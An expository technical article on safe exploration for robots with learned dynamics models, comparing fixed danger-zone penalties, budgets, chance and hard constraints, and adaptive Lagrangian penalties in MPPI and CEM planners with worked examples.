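# Safe exploration with learned models: danger-zone penalties and hard constraints in sampling-based planners

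## How a sampling-based planner uses a learned model

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error when some errors are too harmful to make even once. A robot learning to drive, for example, could break itself or hurt someone. The robot can test actions in simulation before taking them if it learns a model of its own dynamics, which is a function fitted to data that predicts the next state (position, heading, speed) from the current state and the action. A sampling-based planner uses this model to simulate many candidate action sequences, scores the outcomes, and acts on the best sequence or on a weighted average of the sequences. Each simulated sequence, together with the states it leads to, is called a rollout.

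The appeal of planning with a learned model is that a simulated rollout can end in a ditch without damaging the robot. But the planner relies on the model to predict the ditch, and early in learning the model is inaccurate in ways that nobody has yet measured. Researchers disagree about how to keep the robot safe during that period. Some add a large fixed penalty for dangerous states. Others adjust the penalty to the measured risk, build limits into the planner that no gain on the task can override, or confine the robot to states already shown to be safe. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is well suited to comparing these approaches because it accepts almost any cost function, including one that jumps at the edge of a hazard.

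As an example, a small wheeled robot has to cross a flat field to a goal 4 m straight ahead. A circular patch of deep mud with a radius of 0.5 m is centered halfway along the straight route, and the shortest route around it is only about 13 cm longer. Nav2's *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller*, the documentation of a planner for ground robots, gives realistic settings: 1,000 rollouts per decision, 56 steps of 0.05 seconds per rollout, and a top speed of 0.5 m/s. Each rollout therefore spans 2.8 seconds and covers at most 1.4 m. Nav2 provides a ready-made motion model, but this robot has to learn its own because nobody knows beforehand how much its wheels slip on this ground.

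### The learning loop

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) describe a simple version of the loop in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. The robot acts at random for one trial, recording each state, the action it took and the state that followed. It then fits a model to this data. In the next trial, it plans with the model at every time step, executes only the first action of the plan, records what happened, and plans again from the state it actually reached. Before each further trial, it refits the model to all the data recorded so far.

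In *Information Theoretic MPC for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Williams, Wagener and colleagues run much the same loop with MPPI, but their initial data usually come from a human driver or, in simulation, from a controller with access to the true dynamics. This matters for safety because the planner is not yet running during a random first trial, so none of its costs or constraints can protect the robot.

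The planner plans 56 actions but executes only one because a learned model's predictions drift from the robot's real motion. Williams and colleagues train their neural network to predict a single step, and small errors compound when each prediction becomes the input to the next. A short horizon limits how far a rollout can stray, and replanning from the measured state discards the accumulated error at every step. They also simplify the learning problem by having the network predict only accelerations and using ordinary kinematics for the rest. For the robot in the field, the network would learn how wheel commands change speed and turning rate, while the geometry of the field stays fixed.

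Chua and colleagues distinguish prediction errors caused by noise in the system itself from those caused by too little data. Only the lack of data counts as model uncertainty in the sense that matters for exploration, because more data can remove it. To measure this uncertainty, they train five networks, each on a different resampling of the same data. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to diverge where data are scarce. The planner then simulates each candidate action sequence 20 times, divides the simulations among the five networks, and averages the rewards.

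On four simulated tasks, the method reached the final performance of a leading model-free algorithm (one that learns without a dynamics model) in fewer than 100 trials. Among the variants tested, a single network with no measure of uncertainty did worst. On the half-cheetah, a running task, the method needed 8 times fewer samples than one model-free method and 125 times fewer than another. The objective contained only the task reward and didn't mark any states as dangerous, so these figures measure only speed of learning. Still, a robot that learns in fewer trials has fewer chances to damage itself, which is a large part of the reason for learning a model.

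### The MPPI update

At each decision, MPPI starts from a current plan $u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}$, mostly carried over from the previous decision. The version by Williams and colleagues then takes these steps.

1. Draw $K$ sequences of Gaussian noise, $\epsilon^1, \dots, \epsilon^K$, and add each to the plan. This gives $K$ perturbed action sequences.
2. Simulate each sequence in the learned model, starting from the robot's present state.
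3. Sum the cost $S_k$ of each rollout: a cost for every state along the way, a terminal cost for the last state, and a small correction for having sampled around the old plan instead of around zero control.
4. Find the lowest cost, $\rho = \min_k S_k$, and subtract it from all the others.
5. Turn the costs into weights that sum to one:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\left(-(S_k-\rho)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(-(S_j-\rho)/\lambda\right)}$$

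6. Move the plan by the weighted average of the noise: $u_t \leftarrow u_t + \sum_k w_k\,\epsilon_t^k$.
7. Execute $u_0$, shift the remaining actions forward one place, fill the empty place at the end, and start again.

Subtracting $\rho$ doesn't change the weights, because the normalisation cancels it, but it prevents numerical underflow. Without it, if every rollout had a cost of 100,000 or more, every exponential would round to zero and the normalisation would divide by zero.

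The exponential has a derivation behind it, which Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, sets out as a trade-off. Suppose one wants a distribution over action sequences that has a low expected cost but also stays close to a prior distribution $p$, which describes what the controller would do by default. The best compromise is

$$q^*(U) \propto \exp\left(-S(U)/\lambda\right)\,p(U).$$

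Sampling from $q^*$ directly is difficult, so MPPI looks for the Gaussian of fixed spread closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another). That Gaussian has the same mean as $q^*$, and the weighted average in step 6 estimates this mean.

The temperature $\lambda$ controls how selective the average is. In a simplified example, the robot is 1 m short of the centre of the mud and draws three rollouts instead of 1,000: straight ahead, around the left side and around the right side. The cost is just the distance to the goal, in metres, at the end of the rollout, ignoring the time the robot takes to turn. Going straight leaves 1.60 m to cover, and either detour leaves about 1.79 m. At Nav2's default temperature of 0.3, the straight rollout gets a little under half of the weight and each detour about a quarter. At 0.05, the straight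 rollout gets 96%. At 3, the weights are nearly equal, so cost has little effect on the average. However, Honda points out that the sharply peaked distribution at low temperatures takes more samples to approximate, since few random sequences land near the peak.

The cross-entropy method (CEM), which Chua and colleagues use, is the main alternative. It draws action sequences from a Gaussian, simulates them in the model, and keeps the best few, called the elites. It then refits the Gaussian's mean and spread to the elites and draws again, repeating this several times before the robot moves. CEM ignores rollouts outside the elites, whereas MPPI gives every rollout some weight, however small. Implementations of CEM differ in which action they execute. The planner in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) takes the first action of the final mean,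 while *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) takes the first action of the single best rollout. CEM's repeated sampling takes more computing time than MPPI, which usually makes one pass per decision.

### The danger zone and the penalised cost

Nothing so far keeps the robot out of the mud. In the three-rollout example the straight route was in fact the favourite. The simplest remedy is to define a danger zone $D$, a set of states that a designer or a learned classifier has marked as unsafe. In the field, $D$ contains every position within 0.5 m of the centre of the mud. The danger-zone indicator $\mathbf{1}_D(x)$ equals 1 when the state $x$ lies in the zone and 0 otherwise. The penalised cost of a rollout is then

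$$S = S_{\text{task}} + P\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}_D(x_t),$$

where the sum counts the simulated steps spent in the zone and $P$ is the penalty weight. The straight rollout spends 36 of its 56 steps in the mud, so its cost rises from 1.60 to $1.60 + 36P$, while the detours still cost 1.79. Because MPPI exponentiates the cost, each step in the zone multiplies a rollout's weight by $\exp(-P/\lambda)$. With $P = 1$ and a temperature of 0.3 that factor is about 1/28, and after 36 steps the straight rollout has a weight of roughly $10^{-52}$.

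Practitioners use far larger penalties. Nav2 uses a collision penalty of 100,000 in one of its obstacle terms and 1,000,000 in another, and Williams and colleagues used 100,000 for a crash in their early experiments with learned models. It also matters whether the penalty applies at every step or only once per rollout. If it applies at every step, a rollout that clips the edge of the mud for a single step is penalized $P$, and one that drives through the middle is penalized $36P$. If it applies once per rollout, both are penalized $P$.

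The indicator applies to predicted states, so if the model underestimates wheel slip, a rollout can count as clean when the real robot would slide into the mud. Even with a perfect model, the plan can still enter the mud. In the example, the two detours now each have half the weight, and one turns left exactly as much as the other turns right. The turns cancel in the average, so the resulting plan drives straight into the mud, although neither rollout does. Honda warns of this kind of averaging. Williams and colleagues concede that matching the mean might not be enough when the good plans fall into separate groups, though they saw no sign of trouble in practice, even in fields of obstacles. With many noisy rollouts, the two sides are seldom in perfect balance, and one usually wins as the robot gets closer. The risk remains, however, because MPPI scores the rollouts but not the average it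 executes. CEM has the same problem if it executes the mean of elites from both sides, but not if it executes the best single rollout.

### Four forms of safety requirement

The penalty is one way to express "stay out of the mud". *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describe the alternatives. The formulations are easiest to compare in terms of $N$, the number of steps the real robot spends in the danger zone during one crossing.

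With a penalty, the planner minimises the expected value of $S_{\text{task}} + P N$. This is a soft constraint, so the robot may enter the zone whenever doing so lowers $S_{\text{task}}$ by more than $P$ for each step inside. Brunke and colleagues place soft constraints at the lowest of their three safety levels, where the system only encourages compliance. The designer chooses $P$ and then observes how many violations occur.

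A budget on expected violations reverses this. The planner minimises the expected task cost subject to $\mathbb{E}[N] \le d$, where the designer picks $d$. The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a second kind of cost, and a limit on it, to the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of a sequential decision problem. Wachi and colleagues note that the value of a weighted sum of reward and safety cost equals the same weighted sum of their separate values. This lets Lagrangian methods convert a budget into a penalty whose weight the algorithm searches for. But a budget constrains only an average. Driving across the full width of the mud takes 40 steps, so a budget of $d = 2$ permits a robot to do that in one crossing out of 20, provided it stays clear in the other 19. Brunke and colleagues accordingly put budgets on the same low level as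 penalties.

A chance constraint limits how often anything goes wrong at all: $\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \delta$. One has to check whether the probability refers to a whole run or to each step. Brunke and colleagues write it per step, and the difference is large. The detour takes about 165 steps at full speed, and a 1% risk at each, if the risks were independent, would add up to an 81% chance of entering the mud at some point. The version for the whole run, known as a joint chance constraint, is hard to solve directly. Wachi and colleagues describe a common workaround, which rests on the inequality

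$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N].$$

A budget of 0.05 expected steps in the mud therefore guarantees at most a 5% chance of entry, but a 5% chance of entry doesn't guarantee that the robot stays within the budget. A robot that enters the mud in 5% of its crossings and stays for 40 steps each time satisfies a 5% chance constraint, yet it averages 2 steps in the mud per crossing, which is 40 times the budget. Using the budget in place of the chance constraint therefore makes the robot more cautious than intended.

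A hard constraint requires $N = 0$ in every run, even if a violation would help with the task. It is the chance constraint with the permitted probability of failure set to zero. If every route is blocked, a planner with a penalty picks the least bad one, while a planner with a hard constraint has no acceptable plan and must stop or switch to a fallback. Honda observes that limits on actions are easy for MPPI to enforce, because it can clip each sampled command to the permitted range before simulating it. Limits on states are much harder, because the state depends on all the earlier actions through the dynamics. The robot's top speed can therefore be a hard limit from the first day, but staying out of the mud can be one only with some assumption about how wrong the model might be. Brunke and colleagues make the same point about safety guarantees in general, which rest on the assumptions built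 into the problem.

### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

Each of these requirements can apply to the finished controller only, or to every run from the first. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal of the field as satisfying the constraints in both training and deployment, but a method can do well on one and badly on the other. According to Brunke and colleagues, the finished controller must be safe to certify a machine that will work around people, while safety during learning avoids costly hardware failures. Wachi and colleagues report that researchers who also want safety during learning have tended to adopt the strictest form, a limit that holds at every step with probability one, with planetary exploration and medical treatment in mind.

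Suppose the robot needs 30 crossings to learn the field, enters the mud in 12 of them, and never does so again. The finished controller satisfies even a hard constraint against entering the mud, but the learning process included 12 training-time violations. If the mud only dirties the wheels, this is an acceptable way to get a good model. If the robot sinks in the mud, it is lost the first time it enters and never finishes learning.

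A robot that stays well away from the mud while it learns collects no data on how its wheels behave near the edge, where an error of a few centimetres determines whether it goes in. Brunke and colleagues describe the general dilemma that getting a more accurate model requires exploring, which means taking actions that look worse and may be unsafe.

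## The case for penalising danger zones

A fixed penalty is the simplest way to keep a planner out of danger zones, and its advocates see it as more than a stopgap. They argue that it lets a sampling-based planner use danger signals that other planners can't handle, and still choose an action when no plan is safe. Some add that a large enough penalty produces the same behaviour as a constraint. Theorems support that claim, but only if the planner finds the best plan and its model is good enough, and a robot that is still learning can't count on either.

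### A yes-or-no test is enough

*Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou, 2015) compared MPPI with differential dynamic programming, which improves a plan by fitting a quadratic approximation to the cost around it. Such a method can't make much use of a danger-zone indicator, because the indicator is flat both inside and outside the mud, and an approximation fitted on either side doesn't show which direction is safer. MPPI needs only the value of the cost, not its slope. It also doesn't need to differentiate the dynamics, which matters for contact-rich systems, an example given in *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation--Maximization* (2026), and for models that exist only as a simulator.

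The test of a state can therefore be anything a computer can evaluate. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control for Agile Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) gives the example of a constant penalty if the drone hits an obstacle and zero otherwise. The planner in *Learning Neural Observer-Predictor Models for Limb-level Sampling-based Locomotion Planning* (2025) uses a learned network to predict which points in space the robot's body will fill, then counts how many fall in occupied cells of a three-dimensional map. Each point is either in an occupied cell or not, but the count still distinguishes a brush from a full collision. For a vehicle on rough ground, *Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) counts violations of several terrain limits, such as slope and sudden steps, at points under the vehicle.

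In a small test in *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), a standard linear controller, optimal for a quadratic cost, drove a pair of coupled pendulums through a forbidden region from every starting point tried. When MPPI was added, with the obstacle included in its rollouts, the pendulums went around the region and still came to rest where they should. However, the obstacle cost was a smooth bump, so the test supports sampling more than it supports indicator penalties.

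### An action when no plan is safe

When no plan satisfies a hard constraint, the planner has no action to send to the motors, and a fallback has to take over. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) lists the usual causes as disturbances, state estimation errors and a mismatch between the model and the real machine. A robot with a partly learned model always has this mismatch. If a penalty replaces the constraint, the problem always has a solution.

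Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, tested planners that heated a simulated house in Brussels. The house had a heat pump but no cooling, and a test period could begin with the temperature already outside the comfort range, so no controller could avoid every violation. Their "hard" planner therefore used a penalty too, with a weight of 1,000, whereas the soft versions used weights between 0.02 and 2.

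Suppose wheel slip has carried the robot 10 cm into the mud. Every rollout now starts in the danger zone, so a planner that discards rollouts with violations discards them all. A planner that adds a penalty at every step ranks the rollouts by how long they stay in the mud and favours those that leave quickly. If the penalty instead applies once per rollout, every rollout's cost includes the same $P$, MPPI cancels it by subtracting the lowest cost, and the robot continues towards the goal as if the mud weren't there.

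Some researchers who use penalties see no alternative to them. According to *Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation in Unstructured Environments*, MPPI can't explicitly enforce hard limits on states, because it samples actions and simulates them forward.

### A crash cost of 100,000

The best-known evidence that penalties work with a learned model comes from the 2017 experiments of Williams and colleagues. In simulation, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had to fly from one corner of a field to the opposite one without hitting circular obstacles. The cost of each state was

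$$q(x) = (x-x_d)^\top Q\,(x-x_d) + 100{,}000\,C,$$

where $x_d$ is the desired state, $Q$ sets the importance of each kind of error, and $C$ is 1 if the quadrotor has hit an obstacle or the ground and 0 otherwise. The target was 50 m away in each horizontal direction, so the position error cost about 5,000 per step at the start, and one step with a crash cost 20 times that. The temperature was 1. A predicted crash therefore multiplied a rollout's weight by $e^{-100{,}000}$, which a computer rounds to zero.

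Before using the learned model for planning, Williams and colleagues trained it on 30 minutes of flight data. To collect the data, an MPPI planner that used the true dynamics flew the quadrotor after a moving target in a space without obstacles. Without this training, the quadrotor failed repeatedly. The crash penalty couldn't make up for a model that hadn't yet learned how the quadrotor moved.

With the data, Williams and colleagues tried networks with 16, 32 and 64 units in each of two hidden layers. The 32-unit network could cross the field at once, and the other two needed one more round of data collection. After that, all three came within 10% of the cost that the planner achieved with the true dynamics. Their predictions were off by about 1.5 m in position and 0.4 radians in orientation at the end of the 2.5-second horizon, but replanning kept the quadrotor on course. Williams and colleagues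 measured success by total cost relative to the ideal planner and didn't report how many crashes occurred during learning.

They then moved to a real vehicle, a one-fifth-scale rally car called AutoRally, on an oval dirt track about 3 m wide. A human first drove it for 30 minutes in five different styles, one of which was sliding as much as possible. The planner sampled 1,200 rollouts 40 times a second, using this cost for each state:

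$$q(x) = 2.5\,(s-s_{\text{des}})^2 + 100\,M(x,y) + 50\,S_c$$

Here $s$ is the speed and $s_{\text{des}}$ the desired speed. $M$ rises smoothly from 0 at the centre of the track to 1 off it. $S_c$ indicates whether the slip angle, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves, exceeds a threshold. A rollout that contained a crash received a one-time additional penalty of 100,000.

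The car got around the track using only the human driver's data. It drove 45 laps over five training rounds, and retraining on the new data made no noticeable difference. Williams and colleagues suggest that the human's driving was already varied enough. If so, the human had done the risky part of the exploration. For the test runs, the team raised both the desired speed and the slip threshold.

| Desired speed | Slip threshold | Average lap | Top speed | Largest slip | Runs completed |
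|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s (training) | 15.8° | 10.8–11.1 s | 7.5–8.1 m/s | 22–34° | 15 of 15 |
| 10 m/s | 21.5° | 10.3 s | 8.1 m/s | 39° | 3 of 3 |
| 11 m/s | 21.5° | 10.0 s | 8.7 m/s | 35° | 3 of 3 |
| 12 m/s | 21.5° | 9.9 s | 8.6 m/s | 44° | 3 of 3 |
| 13 m/s | 21.5° | 9.7 s | 8.4 m/s | 49° | 2 of 3 |

The car exceeded the slip threshold in every round, and the cost weights partly explain why. When the desired speed is 13 m/s, slowing from 8.4 to 6 m/s adds about 70 to the cost of each step, whereas sliding adds 50. Sliding therefore has the lower cost, so the planner was minimising the cost function as designed when it let the car slide. But when the desired speed is 9 m/s, slowing from 8 to 6 m/s adds only 20, and the car still slid well past the threshold. Model error or the track's loose dirt and deep grooves may be responsible.

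The penalty for a crash was 100,000, twenty times the 5,000 given to a rollout that slid for all 100 of its steps. The car completed 26 of its 27 runs, which is a strong result for a network driving at the limit of grip, but one run still failed despite the large crash penalty.

### How large the penalty has to be

These experiments don't show why the penalty should be 100,000 rather than 1,000. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive a sufficient size from the task. Their argument starts with states from which no action can prevent a violation, which they call irrecoverable. A car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop is in such a state, even though it hasn't hit anyone yet. They assume that an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within $H$ steps, whatever the robot does. For the car, $H$ is roughly the time it needs to stop.

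In their model, the dynamics are deterministic and the robot earns a reward between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ at each step. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. A robot that enters the danger zone never leaves (the zone is absorbing) and receives $-C$ at every step from then on.

An unsafe action looks most attractive if it earns the maximum reward for $H$ steps before the violation. Its total value is then

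$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

A safe action looks least attractive if the robot stays safe forever but earns only the minimum, which is worth $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Every safe action beats every unsafe one if even this worst case is better, and rearranging gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must exceed 0.11 if danger follows within 10 steps and 1.73 if it can take 100. The longer delay requires a larger penalty because the robot collects reward for longer and discounts the penalty more. Both values are far smaller than 100,000, but the robot receives the penalty at every step after a violation, forever. The discounted totals are about 11 and 173, compared with 100 for a perfect run without violations.

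The bound covers the mud only if the robot sinks in it. If the robot can drive out the other side, the penalty stops after 40 steps and the calculation changes. MPPI also sums costs over a fixed number of steps rather than forever, so a cruder bound works for it. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, a 56-step rollout can gain at most 56 from a violation, so any larger penalty makes every rollout without a violation better than every rollout with one. But the planner must also look far enough ahead for the violation to appear in the rollout. A slow robot can stop within 2.8 seconds, whereas a fast car might already be in an irrecoverable state whose consequences lie beyond the horizon.

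### Learning with an imperfect model

Thomas and colleagues extend the result to a learned model by having the model return a set of possible next states instead of a single one. They call the model calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. They compute the value of an action pessimistically, by assuming the worst state in the set at every step. With a calibrated model, this pessimistic value can't be higher than the true value. Since the true value of any unsafe action is below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, any action whose pessimistic value reaches that level must be safe.

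However, the set must be large wherever data are scarce, or it might miss the true state. With a large set, perhaps no action reaches the required level. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the theorem to be useful mainly near states that the robot has already visited, but exploration takes the robot to new states.

Thomas and colleagues tested an algorithm that departs from the theory by averaging over an ensemble of models trained on the same data, instead of taking the worst case. They found that averaging worked better, probably because the worst case was too cautious and hampered exploration. The algorithm starts with data from a random policy, as in the learning loop described earlier, and recalculates $C$ from the rewards seen so far. It uses short simulated rollouts to train a policy, a function that maps each state directly to an action, so it is not a sampling-based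 planner. They considered replanning at every step, but objected that it takes a lot of computing while the robot is moving and optimises only over a short horizon.

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a half-cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. A violation meant that the half-cheetah's head touched the ground or that one of the other robots fell over, and either event ended the episode. The algorithm earned similar or higher rewards than four model-free safety methods, with a fraction of the violations during training. Those methods had neither the penalty nor a model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. A better comparison is with the same algorithm at $C = 0$, which learned about as fast but had more violations. When they fixed $C$ by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower gains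 in reward. The penalty therefore reduced failures during learning, but it didn't achieve the safety that the theorem guarantees for a calibrated model.

### Exact penalty functions

Control engineers have an older argument for penalties, which doesn't depend on discounting or absorbing states. Suppose the mud is a ditch across the whole field, with its near edge 1.5 m from the start and the goal at 4 m. The robot should get as close to the goal as it can without entering the ditch. If it stops at $x$, the task cost is $4-x$, and the constrained solution is to stop at exactly 1.5 m.

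Now replace the constraint with a penalty proportional to the depth of entry:

$$(4-x) + P\max(0,\,x-1.5)$$

Each metre into the ditch saves 1 and adds a penalty of $P$. The robot drives in if $P$ is below 1 and stops at the edge if $P$ is above 1, where raising $P$ further changes nothing. A penalty is called exact if it recovers the constrained solution at a finite weight, as this one does. A penalty on the squared depth would not be exact, because the robot would stop $1/(2P)$ metres past the edge, which is 5 cm for $P=10$ and above zero for any finite $P$.

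The threshold of 1 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the task cost would fall if the edge moved back a little. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (Jerez, Goulart and colleagues, 2013) gives the general theorem. If a convex problem has an optimal solution and satisfies a standard duality condition, the penalty is exact when its weight exceeds the largest multiplier. A planner solves a new problem at every step, so the weight has to exceed the largest multiplier over all the states from which a solution exists. Jerez and colleagues note that this number is generally unknown in advance and that designers find a weight by tuning.

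Exact penalties also help when the constraint is impossible to meet, because the solution approaches the one with the smallest violation as the weight grows. *Particle MPC for Uncertain and Learning-Based Control* (Dyro, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) uses them for this reason in a planner that learns its model. *Linearized Gaussian Processes for Fast Data-driven Model Predictive Control* (2018) uses them when a simplified version of the planning problem has no solution but the full problem does.

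A danger-zone indicator isn't an exact penalty in this sense, because it records whether the robot is in the ditch and not how deep. It can still keep the robot out at a finite weight. If a penalty $P$ applies once for stopping anywhere in the ditch, the robot's best option inside is to go all the way to the goal, which saves 2.5, so any $P$ above 2.5 is enough. But when the robot is already so deep that no rollout gets it out, an indicator adds the same penalty to every rollout and the robot drives on towards the goal, whereas a penalty on depth makes it back up towards the edge. *Geometric Model Predictive Path Integral for Agile UAV Control* (2025) uses a graded collision penalty in its drone controller instead of a binary one, arguing that this allows a better-informed choice among rollouts.

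### The best plan and a good enough model

These results all describe the best solution to the penalised problem, which a planner may not find. The field with its round patch of mud isn't convex, because the robot can go left or right but not through the middle. On such problems, according to *A recursively feasible and convergent Sequential Convex Programming procedure* (2018), a solver that works through a series of convex approximations can settle on a plan that violates the constraints, even with the penalty. MPPI can also miss the best solution, because it evaluates only the rollouts it samples. In *Path Integral Control with Rollout Clustering and Dynamic Obstacles*, Patrick and Bakolas (2024) show several cases in which the weighted average of the rollouts isn't safe.

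Since nobody knows the threshold, the natural response is to choose an enormous weight. But *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) describes the point at which the penalty is so large that the optimiser can no longer detect changes in the original objective. In single-precision arithmetic, 36 steps in the mud at 1,000,000 each add up to 36 million, where neighbouring representable numbers are 4 apart. Two such rollouts that end 19 cm apart in distance to the goal would get the same cost. This does no harm while some rollouts avoid the mud, but when none do, the planner cannot use differences this small to choose among them.

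Chance causes a deeper difficulty. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch a version of their bound for random dynamics. An action counts as safe if the robot can keep its probability of ever reaching danger below $p$, and any other action leads to danger within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. One condition on the penalty is then

$$C\,(q\gamma^H - p) > r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^H) - (1-p)\,r_{\min}.$$

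They remark that $q$ can't exceed $p$. But then the factor multiplying $C$ is negative, and with rewards between 0 and 1 the right-hand side is positive, so no positive penalty satisfies the condition. With a threshold of 5%, for instance, an action with a 4.9% risk and one with a 5.1% risk incur almost the same expected penalty, so no value of $C$ can guarantee that the robot prefers the former. The bound is usable only if there is a clear gap between nearly safe actions and nearly hopeless ones. With $p$ at 5%, $q$ at 50% and $H = 10$, $C$ would have to exceed about 1.4, some 13 times the deterministic value.

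*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) avoids the threshold by seeking the policy with the lowest possible probability of ending in danger. In its theorem, the required penalty is the range of rewards multiplied by the longest expected time to finish, divided by a measure of how much the robot's choices affect its chance of a safe ending. With rewards between −1 and 0 and a longest expected time of 200 steps, the penalty is 200 if the outcome depends entirely on the robot's choices (a measure of 1) and 2,000 if the measure is 0.1. In experiments in a small grid world with lava, penalties that were too small produced unsafe policies, and penalties that were too large slowed learning. The theorem applies only if entering the danger zone ends the run.

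Even a perfectly chosen penalty acts only on predicted violations, and the quadrotor's position error of 1.5 m after 2.5 seconds is large enough that a predicted near miss could be a collision in reality, or the reverse. A hard constraint on the predicted states has the same weakness. Liebeskind and colleagues note that their heating controller keeps the real building within its comfort limits only as far as the model and the forecasts are accurate. Dyro and colleagues impose their constraints on every system in a sample of possible systems, and they can guarantee safety only if the real system is in the sample.

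A large penalty has an advantage when the planner averages over several learned models, as the one by Chua and colleagues does. If one network in five predicts that a rollout will enter the mud, the average penalty is $P/5$. With $P = 100{,}000$ that is still 20,000, which is enough to rule the rollout out. With $P = 1$ it is only 0.2, and the four networks that predict a clean run largely determine the rollout's score. But early in learning the networks may disagree about every route, and the planner then has to choose among rollouts that at least one of them predicts will be dangerous. A fixed penalty also can't help where all five networks make the same mistake.

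## The case for adjusting the penalty to measured risk

The rally car experiments show how a fixed weight can stop working. When the desired speed was 9 m/s, the sliding penalty in the cost function outweighed the cost of slowing down, but at 13 m/s it no longer did, even though the car and track were the same.

A very large weight avoids this problem but can make the planner too cautious. In *SIT-LMPC*, Zang, Amine and colleagues (2026) found that on a simulated race track, a high fixed penalty for leaving the track gave slow laps, while a low one made the car unsafe. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) describe the same dilemma for planners that learn their models, and add that the right setting can change during training. Both groups conclude that the planner should set the weight itself, using some measurement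 of risk.

### The price of a budget

The standard method is the Lagrangian one, which turns a budget of $d$ expected steps in the mud per crossing into a penalty. For each weight $P$ that the algorithm tries, the planner minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{task}}] + P\,(\mathbb{E}[N]-d).$$

Since $Pd$ is a constant, the planner does the same work as with a fixed penalty. $P$ is now the Lagrange multiplier of the budget, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a learned price. The price rises while the robot exceeds the budget and can fall once the robot is more careful than the budget requires. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the usual update, which in the terms used here is

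$$P_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; P_k + \eta\,(N_k - d)\right),$$

where $N_k$ is the number of steps in the mud on crossing $k$ and $\eta$ is a step size.

Suppose that $d = 2$, $\eta = 0.0001$ and the penalty weight $P$ starts at zero. As in the earlier example, the robot chooses its route 1 m short of the centre of the mud. For simplicity, assume it takes the lowest-cost rollout. A detour has a cost of 1.79 and the straight rollout has a cost of $1.60 + 36P$, so the straight rollout stops being the lowest-cost option when $P$ reaches about 0.0053.

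| Crossing | Price | Cost of straight rollout | Route taken | Steps in mud | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.60 | straight | 40 | 0.0038 |
| 2 | 0.0038 | 1.74 | straight | 40 | 0.0076 |
| 3 | 0.0076 | 1.87 | detour | 0 | 0.0074 |

Each clean crossing now lowers the penalty by 0.0002. By crossing 15 it is down to 0.0052, and the robot drives through the mud again. From then on it does so once in every 20 crossings, an average of exactly 2 steps in the mud per crossing. This meets the budget, but a designer who wanted the robot to stay out of the mud should have set $d$ to zero. The penalty would then never fall, and the robot would enter the mud only twice. A step size ten times larger would reduce the two entries to one, and preventing that one as well would require a starting penalty above zero.

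Stooke and colleagues saw the same swings, in a less regular form, when they tested the update on simulated robots that had to reach goals among hazards. In most of the tasks, the safety cost overshot its limit or oscillated around it. The update adds up past errors, so the penalty weight rises late and stays high after the excess has gone. A larger step size shrank the oscillations, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues therefore added two terms to the weight. One is proportional to the current excess over the limit, and the other responds to any increase in the safety cost, even below the limit. The proportional term damped most of the oscillations, and the other term removed the remaining overshoot in an example with a four-legged robot.

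These robots learned policies without a dynamics model, and a policy takes many updates to adapt to a new penalty. A planner can use the new penalty at its next decision, which removes that part of the delay but not the wait for violations to happen. For learned policies, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a cycle of too little penalty followed by too much, even with a single multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports smaller oscillations with a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, but only in simulation.

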